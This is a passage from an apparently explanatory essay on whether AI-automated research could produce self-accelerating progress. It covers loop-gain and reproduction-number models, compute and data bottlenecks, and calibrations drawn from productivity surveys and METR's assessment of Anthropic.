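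The switch to AI labour could also cause a large jump in the speed of progress, whether or not the loop gain is above the threshold of 1. If AI systems supplied 100 times as much labour as the human staff had, progress would be about 16 times as fast (100^0.6), and the first doubling of efficiency would take about three weeks instead of a year. With ρ = 0.75, progress would slow from then on, but efficiency would still rise a thousandfold in the first 15 months. Progress would not fall back to its old speed until efficiency had risen about a millionfold.

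Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) treats the initial jump and the later acceleration as separate quantities for this reason. It also adds an upper limit to efficiency, which the Jones model lacks. Ord points out that diminishing returns alone can never stop progress in the standard models, because those models use simple power laws. In Forethought's version, the returns to research fall by a fixed amount with each doubling of efficiency and reach zero at the limit. If returns start at 1.5 and the limit is 30 doublings away, they reach 1 after ten doublings, when efficiency has risen about a thousandfold. Progress accelerates until that point and then slows.

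The step from A to L simplifies in two ways. First, A measures the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Cunningham and colleagues also give a version that tracks the two efficiencies separately, in which running models more efficiently adds a second feedback loop to the one through better models. Second, better algorithms could make AI researchers faster or more capable instead of more numerous. Forethought applies crowding only to the number of researchers working in parallel. With λ = 0.6, 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress 7.7 times, but the original number thinking 30 times as fast would speed it up 30 times, if nothing else held them back.

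### When AI does only part of the research

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies when people still do part of the work. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The loop gain is then

k = returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

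and progress accelerates on fixed outside inputs if k is above 1. The last two factors are elasticities. To see where the condition comes from, suppose efficiency rises by 1%. Growing difficulty lowers the growth rate by β per cent. The rise in efficiency also makes AI more capable, which increases research effort by some percentage, x. That raises the growth rate by λ × x per cent. The growth rate therefore rises overall if λ × x is greater than β, or (λ/β) × x > 1, and x is the product of the last two factors.

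The returns to research, λ/β, are the same as before. They measure how much efficiency the research effort eventually buys, whoever supplies the effort.

The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which research effort rises when a model becomes 1% more capable. It depends on how large a part AI plays in research. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so if running AI researchers takes 20% of research spending, 1% more of them raises research effort by 0.2%. If a model that is 1% more capable is as useful as 0.5% more copies of the old one, the response is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues consider the response the hardest of the three factors to measure.

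The response of capability to efficiency measures how much better models become when algorithms improve and computing power stays the same. Its value depends on the arbitrary scale used for capability, but k does not. Suppose capability rises by 4% for each 1% rise in efficiency. With the values above and ρ = 1.5, k is 1.5 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.6. On a scale where capability rises by 8%, each 1% rise in capability adds half as much to research, so the second factor falls to 0.05 and k is still 0.6.

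The simpler condition is the special case in which AI supplies all the research effort. If capability means the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, a 1% rise in efficiency raises both capability and research effort by 1%. The last two factors are then both 1, so k = λ/β.

Full automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. In the partly automated example, the last two factors multiply to 0.4, so k would be above 1 if ρ were above 2.5. In the fully automated example with ρ = 0.75, k is below 1.

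The loop gain can also change as AI takes over more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. Suppose AI did 80% of the tasks at no cost, and no amount of work on those tasks could make up for neglecting the others. The human researchers would all move to the remaining 20%, where they could put in five times as much work per task, so research output could rise at most fivefold. A permanent set of human-only tasks would therefore stop the acceleration. But if the set shrank to 10%, the limit would rise to ten times the original output, and at 5% it would be twenty times.

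The ceiling rises faster as the human-only share falls if abundant work on some tasks can partly replace work on others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. In the task model, σ is below 1 and the ceiling is the human-only share raised to the power −1/(1−σ). With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 25 times the original output for a human-only share of 20%, 100 times for 10% and 400 times for 5%.

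Acceleration in this model requires two conditions. If a 1% rise in the level of AI technology increases the supply of AI labour by η per cent and shrinks the human-only share by μ per cent, they are

λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

Human-only tasks eventually hold back progress if the supply of AI labour grows fast enough but the human-only share of tasks shrinks too slowly. If instead the share shrinks fast enough but the supply grows too slowly, the laboratory spreads nearly the same AI labour over more and more tasks. Both conditions can be met even if the human-only share never reaches zero, so the existence of tasks that AI cannot yet do does not rule out acceleration.

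### Experiments and the supply of computing power

AI researchers also need chips for experiments, which the task model leaves out. A laboratory could have a million excellent ideas and still have to wait for the computing power to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power for experiments. If AI supplies the labour and the number of chips is fixed, the conditions for an eventual explosion are:

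- σ above 1: λ > β, as in the model without experiments.
- σ equal to 1: λ multiplied by the labour share of research must exceed β.
- σ below 1: β must be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because a constant human staff would then already produce an explosion. Forethought assumes σ equals 1. This assumption halves the loop gain if labour and experiments matter equally.

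These conditions apply in the long run, after AI labour has become far more plentiful than computing power. Before then, the loop gain can be quite different. The next table uses ρ = 1.5, as before, and gives labour and computing power equal weight. The first column shows AI labour relative to computing power, scaled so that the two contribute equally at 1.

| AI labour relative to computing power | k if σ = 0.5 | k if σ = 1 | k if σ = 2 |
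|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 1.36 |

If labour and computing power are complements (σ = 0.5) and labour is scarce at first, progress initially accelerates because extra labour makes much better use of the available chips. Once efficiency has risen fivefold, k falls to 1 and the acceleration ends. If the two inputs are substitutes (σ = 2), k starts low and rises as labour becomes the more important input. A laboratory that observed k above 1 today could therefore be at the start of a short burst, while a value below 1 would not rule out a later runaway.

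There are reasonable arguments for both values. More labour can replace experiments if researchers use it to choose better ideas, design each test more carefully and learn more from small tests. But some algorithms work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test their ideas near full scale.

Whitfill and Wu therefore also consider a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the best current model. Better algorithms do not increase this number, because they raise the effective size of the experiments and of the best model equally. But if AI systems learned to predict large-scale results from ever smaller experiments, the same chips could run more useful tests. They estimated both versions from company data and got opposite answers about whether labour and computing power are substitutes.

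A shortage of computing power could also weaken the link between efficiency and capability. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop improving capability once a laboratory lacked the chips to exploit them, and k would be zero. Past progress may exaggerate this problem, though, because researchers had little reason to look for algorithms suited to fixed computing power while their supply of chips was growing every year. They might find such algorithms if that growth stopped.

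### Data and work that is easy to check

Better algorithms may not make models much more capable if good training data runs out. Cunningham and colleagues report opposing views of this risk. One study argues that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage would matter less. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Some of that progress may be hard to repeat, since a laboratory can remove the worst text from its training data only once. But AI systems could help create new data, for example by designing tasks that models learn from through trial and error.

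AI may also improve mainly at work whose results are easy to check. A program can measure within minutes whether a change makes training code run faster, while it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. The gains from easily checked work can also be limited. If software already runs a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, further work can at most double the speed.

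Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's effect on most other work grew no faster than before. For example, if algorithmic efficiency grew twice as fast but each 1% gain in efficiency raised broad capability by only half as much as before, broad capability would grow at the same rate. Narrow progress could still spread if it led to a more general discovery, such as a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

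The narrow skills must also be the ones that research depends on. If AI can speed up coding but can't choose research directions, choosing them is another task only humans can do, and its share of the work has to shrink for the acceleration to last.

### Revenue and hardware inside the loop

So far, the supply of chips has been an outside input. But more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. Capability also affects spending through expectations, because most of the money AI laboratories spend comes from investors rather than customers.

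A single elasticity is not enough when more than one stock is growing. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek derived the general condition in a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI companies. The condition uses a matrix like the one for children and adults in an epidemic. Each entry gives the percentage change in one stock's speed of increase when another stock, or the same one, is 1% larger. The following example uses the same numbers as the epidemic.

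| | Effect on the speed of algorithmic improvement | Effect on the speed at which computing power increases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more algorithmic efficiency | +0.8% | +0.6% |
| 1% more computing power | +0.3% | +0.5% |

If computing power were fixed, a 1% rise in efficiency would raise the speed of algorithmic improvement by only 0.8%, so the percentage growth rate of efficiency would fall. If efficiency were fixed, the growth rate of computing power would fall for the same reason. But if both are 1% larger, the speed at which each increases rises by 1.1%, so both percentage growth rates rise. The dominant eigenvalue of the matrix is 1.1, and progress accelerates because it is above 1.

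The eigenvalue and the loop gain are different numbers, but both cross 1 at the same point when algorithmic efficiency is the only stock that grows. In that case, the matrix has a single entry, which is 1 − β + λ when AI does all the research. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the eigenvalue is 1.2 and the loop gain is 1.5.

Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition for accelerating progress as a sum of three terms, assuming that stocks of chips and data grow in proportion to the economic output that pays for them. The first term is the loop gain k, with computing power and data held fixed. The second is for the loop in which revenue pays for more training data and larger training runs, which make AI more capable even if algorithms never improve. The third is for the loop in which revenue pays for AI researchers and experiments that improve the algorithms. Progress accelerates if the terms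 add up to more than 1, so a k of 0.6 would be enough if the other two were 0.2 and 0.3. AI that helped design better chips would add another loop, and Cunningham and colleagues list hardware research among the extensions still to be made.

Whether AI progress counts as self-sustaining therefore depends partly on which inputs count as external, much as climate scientists can treat ice sheets as either a forcing or a feedback. If the number of chips is fixed, acceleration has to come from software alone. If chips bought with AI revenue count as part of the feedback, a weaker software loop is enough for acceleration, but the cycle is slower because chips and data centres take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration covers only the software loop, partly for this reason.

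## Estimates of the feedback in AI research so far

Nobody has measured the loop gain, k, directly. Researchers have estimated its factors separately, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues multiplied them together in a rough calibration. The earliest estimates are of the returns to research, ρ, which economists could study before AI models did any useful research.

### Returns to research in older software

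Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated ρ for five kinds of software in 2024. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of their paper, gives most weight to the chess engine Stockfish, which has unusually complete records. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its play. Extra computing time also improves play by a known amount, so the researchers could express each update as a gain in efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated ρ for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error follows a bell curve, there is about a 13% chance that the true value is above 1.

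The other four fields were computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles. For each, the researchers had only one average rate of progress and measured effort by counting the people who published in the field. Each estimate therefore combines one data point with a starting assumption about which values are plausible. All four central estimates were above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1.

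Some of these data also do not measure how many more AI researchers a fixed number of chips could run. The computer vision data measure the computing power needed to train a program, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a program needs. Hardware improved at a similar pace to software, and faster chips may have let researchers try ideas that were impractical before, so some of the progress attributed to research may depend on hardware. Epoch AI concludes that the data are consistent with a runaway in software alone but are not strong evidence for one. They are better evidence that software is unusual, since the same researchers put ρ for the whole US economy at about 0.25.

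### From computer vision to automated AI research

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from evidence of this kind that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. They considered two further obstacles, the months it takes to train a new model and the computing power needed for experiments. Better algorithms have made both training and experiments more efficient in the past, so AI laboratories might keep shortening them as progress sped up. This is a reason to think a runaway is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely one is.

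Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden attempted that later in 2025, in the Forethought model with an upper limit on efficiency. They started from Erdil and colleagues' estimate for computer vision and adjusted it for the differences between that field and a laboratory where AI does all the research.

| Adjustment | Reason | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
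| × 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Models also improve after their main training, for example through better prompting | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers have no new, larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The final number is closer to k than to ρ because it already includes the effect of better AI on research. In the model's terms, ρ is 2.4. Labour supplies half of the research effort, so the loop gain is 1.2.

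Davidson and Houlden put the range at 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of their median of 1.2, and spread the probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. The probability of acceleration, which requires a value above 1, is then ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%, which they round to 60%. This result follows from the median and width they chose, so it is only as reliable as the adjustments.

Several of the adjustments are large enough to change the answer. The factor of 2 for more capable models is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the final estimate to 1.0, using 2.5 would raise it to 1.5, and leaving the adjustment out would give 0.6. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

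### Whether labour can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, which Forethought assumes to be 1, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

The method relies on changes in prices. The price of computing power fell sharply over this period, while wages did not. A company that can easily replace staff with computing power should respond by buying much more computing power per employee. When the price of computing power fell by 1% relative to wages, computing power per employee rose by about 2.58%, so the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this evidence, labour and computing power are good substitutes.

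The second version counts experiments near the size of a company's largest models. These models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing power got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not easily replace these experiments with staff. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra labour is useless without more experiments.

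The same shift in spending supports opposite conclusions depending on whether the useful input is computing power or large experiments, and the data cannot show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixed ratio makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies adjust it. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90% of the company's research and development computing power and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio would not affect σ if it were the same every year, but could affect it a lot if the true ratio changed over time. The headcounts also include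 staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

### A first calibration of the loop gain

To calculate the loop gain, Cunningham and colleagues needed values for the response of research effort to capability, the response of capability to efficiency, and ρ. They got ρ by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid when progress is steady. Efficiency had roughly tripled every year, as had staff numbers and computing power, so ρ is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

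Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one scale. One point is about the difference between two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus model, 4.7 and 4.8. Across many models, the index rises by about 4.5 points each time training computing power doubles, or about 6.5 points each time its natural logarithm rises by 1. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power. If capability is e raised to the power of the index, the response of capability to efficiency is then 6.5.

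If ρ = 1, k is 6.5 times the proportional rise in research effort per index point. With outside inputs fixed, progress therefore accelerates if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

No study has measured that factor, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough check using productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic staff who had used a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold gain on average. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. This is below the 15% threshold, and

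k = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

At this value, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 index points, which raise research effort by 48%. That eventually raises efficiency by another 48%, less than the 100% needed to repeat the original doubling. For k to average 1, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the 16 points.

The gain is much smaller in a broader survey. Technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable by March 2026, based on median answers to different questions, which gives a k of 0.14 to 0.28. The same workers estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. If their work was worth twice as much with AI by March 2026, the increase over that year was only a factor of 1.54, which gives a k of 0.18.

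Another method doesn't rely on productivity surveys. Cunningham and colleagues infer from research published in 2023 that improving a model by one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the old one. How much that adds to research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. If the share were 20%, each point would add 3 to 6%, and k would be between 0.2 and 0.4. Even if a point were worth 30% more copies, k would exceed 1 only if the share were above one half. AI companies don't publish this share, and the 2023 research predates the models now used in AI research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't report the share itself.

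That growth also weakens the estimate of ρ. If running AI models made up 5% of research spending, a jump of this size would make research effort grow much faster than threefold a year. The ratio of growth rates would fall to about 0.7 even if research were as productive as before, because efficiency responds to effort with a delay.

### What reported productivity leaves out

The calibration averages k over the whole period since February 2025, so the current value could be much higher. Suppose that the first 12 index points raised productivity by a factor of 1.6 and the last four raised it by a factor of 2.5. Productivity would still have risen fourfold in total, and the average k would still be 0.56. But k would have been about 0.25 over the first 12 points and about 1.5 over the last four, so progress would already have become self-sustaining.

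Cunningham and colleagues think the productivity gain per point is probably rising. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An early language model that got slightly better at completing sentences was still no use for writing research code.

Productivity gains on individual tasks also overstate the growth in research effort, which makes k look too high. One reason is that people do more of the tasks that AI makes easy. A researcher who can produce a chart in one minute instead of ten may make many more charts, including some that weren't worth making before. Clawdbytes (2026) reports that the median increase in speed in the METR survey was threefold, well above the increase in value.

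Research effort also depends on computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, a fourfold rise in labour alone doubles research effort, and k is half as large as it would be if labour were the only input.

| Reported gain over 16 points | Source of the figure | k if all research effort rises as much | k if labour is half of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Technical workers, value of work (lower median) | 0.14 | 0.07 |
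| 2 | Technical workers, value of work (upper median) | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Technical workers, speed | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff | 0.56 | 0.28 |

Workers may also overestimate the benefit. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in its survey, perhaps because they knew of earlier research that found a gap between perceived and actual gains. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it considered the company's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that well-informed Anthropic employees would say their work has sped up by a factor closer to 1.5 than to 4. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate of 2 for coding alone. Cunningham and colleagues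 also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Counts of output don't rely on people's memory, but they need interpretation. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated what this could mean for research. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and more code can partly make up for less of their other work, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83. His other models also gave factors above 2.

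Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. Code that takes little effort to write may be longer or serve less promising ideas. If so, we can infer little about research from an eightfold rise in code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

### Efficiency gains that need more computing power

The calibration also needs the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which researchers cannot observe directly. They usually estimate it from the improvement in AI models that growth in training computing power does not explain. For example, if models improved as much as a sixfold increase in computing power would predict, but computing power only doubled, researchers conclude that algorithms became three times as efficient.

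Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenged this method in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team found that algorithms for pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some improvements therefore have their full effect only in large training runs, but the usual method counts the whole gain as algorithmic progress.

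Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic quality. Suppose both start at 100, so capability is 10,000. If both double, capability rises to 40,000. The usual method divides capability by computing power, so measured efficiency doubles from 100 to 200. But if algorithmic quality had doubled while computing power stayed at 100, capability would still be 10,000.

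This affects two factors of k. If the number of chips were fixed, efficiency might grow at the slower rate, which would lower ρ. The response of capability to efficiency might also be less than 6.5, because a better algorithm would no longer be equivalent to more computing power. The next table changes only ρ and keeps research effort growing threefold a year. It includes two higher estimates that also count improvements in later stages of training.

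| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | ρ | k with a fourfold productivity gain | k with a twofold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 times (pretraining, the calibration's value) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

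The choice of growth rate can put k on either side of the threshold. The tenfold estimate, which Anson Ho published in February 2026, gives a k of 1.18 with the same productivity figure. Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is not yet strong enough therefore depends on their choice of an older, lower estimate of progress, as well as on the survey. Later stages of training have become more important since that older estimate, which favours the higher ones. But much of a tenfold gain could depend on growing computing power, and nobody has measured how much.

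The Forethought estimate has the same weakness, although Davidson and Houlden allowed for it. Their factor of 9/16 comes from comparing two measurements of progress in computer vision, one of which holds capability fixed. The gap that Gundlach and colleagues found would justify a smaller factor of ln 1.5 / ln 2.5, or 0.44, which would lower the final estimate from 1.2 to 0.9. That factor may be too low, though, if a fixed supply of chips led laboratories to look for different algorithms.

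### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence, based on the speed of progress at one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They compared the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025.

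Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

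Outsiders can't check that share. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had been slightly more cautious in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

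Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post for the AI Futures Project, infer that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, an effect this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They think the extra research productivity from each index point must have been increasing, which the average in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would hide.

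Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a modest increase in overall speed implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. If algorithms and the computing power used for training once contributed equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must become nine times as productive, because algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour productivity. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

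The same reasoning shows a large gap between the growth data and the surveys. For AI to multiply overall progress by 1.7, labour must be about 5.8 times as productive, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which is well above the 1.5 to 4 that people suggested for Anthropic in the spring. Either AI became much more useful within months, or something else explains part of the acceleration. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of it, labour needs to be only 2.7 times as productive, which is within the range of the earlier estimates.

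Other evidence suggests that AI is contributing more. Favaro and Clark compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This improvement matters more than the growth in code, because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that could hold back an automated laboratory. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

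Cunningham and colleagues give reasons besides shortages of computing power and data to expect such limits. For example, local opposition has already stopped some data centres. In one METR study, AI agents quickly found cheap ways to speed up the training of a small language model, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. METR's doubled rate also concerns well-specified tasks, which might not reveal a limit on judgement or originality.

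Forecasts have also moved quickly in both directions. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) pushed back the date for fully automated coding by three to five years, partly because its developers had come to expect less acceleration from AI before that point. Eleven months later, the group moved its dates much earlier, and the METR assessment was the largest single reason. Much of this change therefore depends on evidence that neither the forecasters nor their readers can see.

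AI research can accelerate a lot while k stays below 1. If the AI effect settled at 1.7 while outside inputs kept growing steadily, the formula 1/(1 − k) would give a k of only 0.41. Whether k is now above 1 depends on how much each recent improvement in models has added to research.

The two staff reports from Anthropic allow a very rough estimate of k. Between April and early November 2026, the reported gain tripled, from four to twelve times. The company's models improved by 16 index points in at most 19 months after February 2025. At that pace, they would gain at least five points in about six months. With ρ = 1 and labour as half of research effort, k would be at most about 0.7. If research effort rose as much as labour productivity, the upper limit would be about 1.4. Whether these reports are compatible with self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on the weight of labour in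 research, which Whitfill and Wu's data could not determine.

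## A reproduction number and a generation time for AI research

The loop gain determines whether AI progress would speed itself up, but not how quickly. Epidemiologists need both the reproduction number and the generation time to work out how fast an outbreak grows. In 2026, Mikhail Burtsev adapted the reproduction number to AI research, and Toby Ord adapted the generation time.

### Burtsev's threshold

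Burtsev measures capability, x, by how cheaply AI systems can complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.01 means that the tasks cost about 1% less. Three quantities determine what follows from such a gain:

- The recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which a 1% gain would raise research productivity if the laboratory could use all of it.
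- The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and deployment.
- The frontier hardness, σ, is the percentage by which a 1% advance lowers the productivity of further research, because the easier problems are gone.

The reproduction number for AI research is then

R_AI = χ × a / σ

With invented values of a = 0.6, χ = 0.5 and σ = 0.4, R_AI is 0.75. If the laboratory improves its testing so that 80% of the benefit survives (χ = 0.8), R_AI rises to 1.2, even though its models are no more capable. Closure differs from autonomy, because a laboratory whose staff review AI-written code quickly can have a high χ, while one whose autonomous agents mostly produce failed experiments has a low χ.

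The threshold follows from the fate of a small lead. Suppose capability is rising at speed v and a laboratory gets ahead of its expected path by a small amount y. It now faces harder problems, which slow it by v × σ × y. Its better AI also speeds it up by v × χ × a × y, but only after a delay τ, because the improvement first has to reach the systems that do the research. The lead therefore changes at the rate

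dy/dt = v × [χ × a × y(t − τ) − σ × y(t)]

The lead stays constant if χ × a equals σ, which means R_AI = 1. To see what happens otherwise, suppose the lead grows in proportion to e^(s × t). Substituting this and dividing by v × σ gives

1 + s/(v × σ) = R_AI × e^(−s × τ)

At s = 0, the left side is 1 and the right side is R_AI. As s increases, the left side rises and the right side falls. If R_AI is above 1, the two sides meet at a positive s, and the lead grows. If R_AI is below 1, they cannot meet at any positive s, and the lead fades. The delay affects how fast the lead grows or fades, but not whether it grows or fades.

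This is the epidemic relation between growth rate and reproduction number, with a particular pattern of generation times. The lead behaves like a patient who becomes infectious after a time τ, then infects others at the rate v × χ × a and recovers at the rate v × σ. The average number of infections per patient is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. The v cancels out, leaving χ × a / σ.

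### How it relates to the loop gain

R_AI equals the loop gain, k, if both use the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency as the measure of capability. In the Jones model, σ is the difficulty exponent β. If AI does all the research, χ × a is the crowding exponent λ, so R_AI and k both equal λ/β. If people do part of the work, χ × a is λ times the two other elasticities in the loop, and R_AI still equals k.

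Burtsev's version adds the delay and separates closure from the recursive gain. This separation matters for the existing estimates. Engineers who report a fourfold rise in productivity may be counting all the work they finish, including work that later fails in testing. Their answers could capture most of *a* but miss the losses in χ. Neither *a* nor χ has been estimated directly, and their product is the link that METR (2026) calls the most uncertain in the elasticity model.

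### Speed without criticality

Because v cancels out, fast progress can be subcritical. A laboratory that doubles its research throughput moves twice as fast, but it also reaches harder problems twice as fast, so R_AI stays the same. In practice, speed and R_AI are harder to separate. Burtsev notes that extra computing power can also raise closure or shorten the development cycle. Extra staff could instead lower a, because if people and AI can do the same work, hiring more people reduces AI's share of research.

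A system that has just become supercritical can also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary one. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, σ is 0.4 and the delay is six months. At R_AI = 1.05, a small lead takes about 39 years to double, which is far too slow to show up on a chart of AI progress. At R_AI = 1.5, it takes about four years.

Faster research shortens these times, but the delay limits how much. Suppose R_AI is 2, the delay is six months and growing difficulty erodes a lead at a rate of 10% a year. The lead then doubles in 7.6 years. Ten times the throughput reduces this to 1.3 years, and another tenfold increase reduces it to seven months. More throughput cannot bring it below six months, because an improvement takes that long to feed back into research.

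### Four scenarios

Burtsev simulated the model with different values of a. Capability is on a scale from 0 (today's level) to 1 (the limit of the current research approach). AGI (artificial general intelligence, here broad competence across a chosen set of tasks) is at 0.5, and ASI (artificial superintelligence, here much better performance on the same tasks) is at 0.8. Closure starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1, and the delay is six months. The peak values of R_AI below follow from Burtsev's formulas.

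| Scenario | a | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

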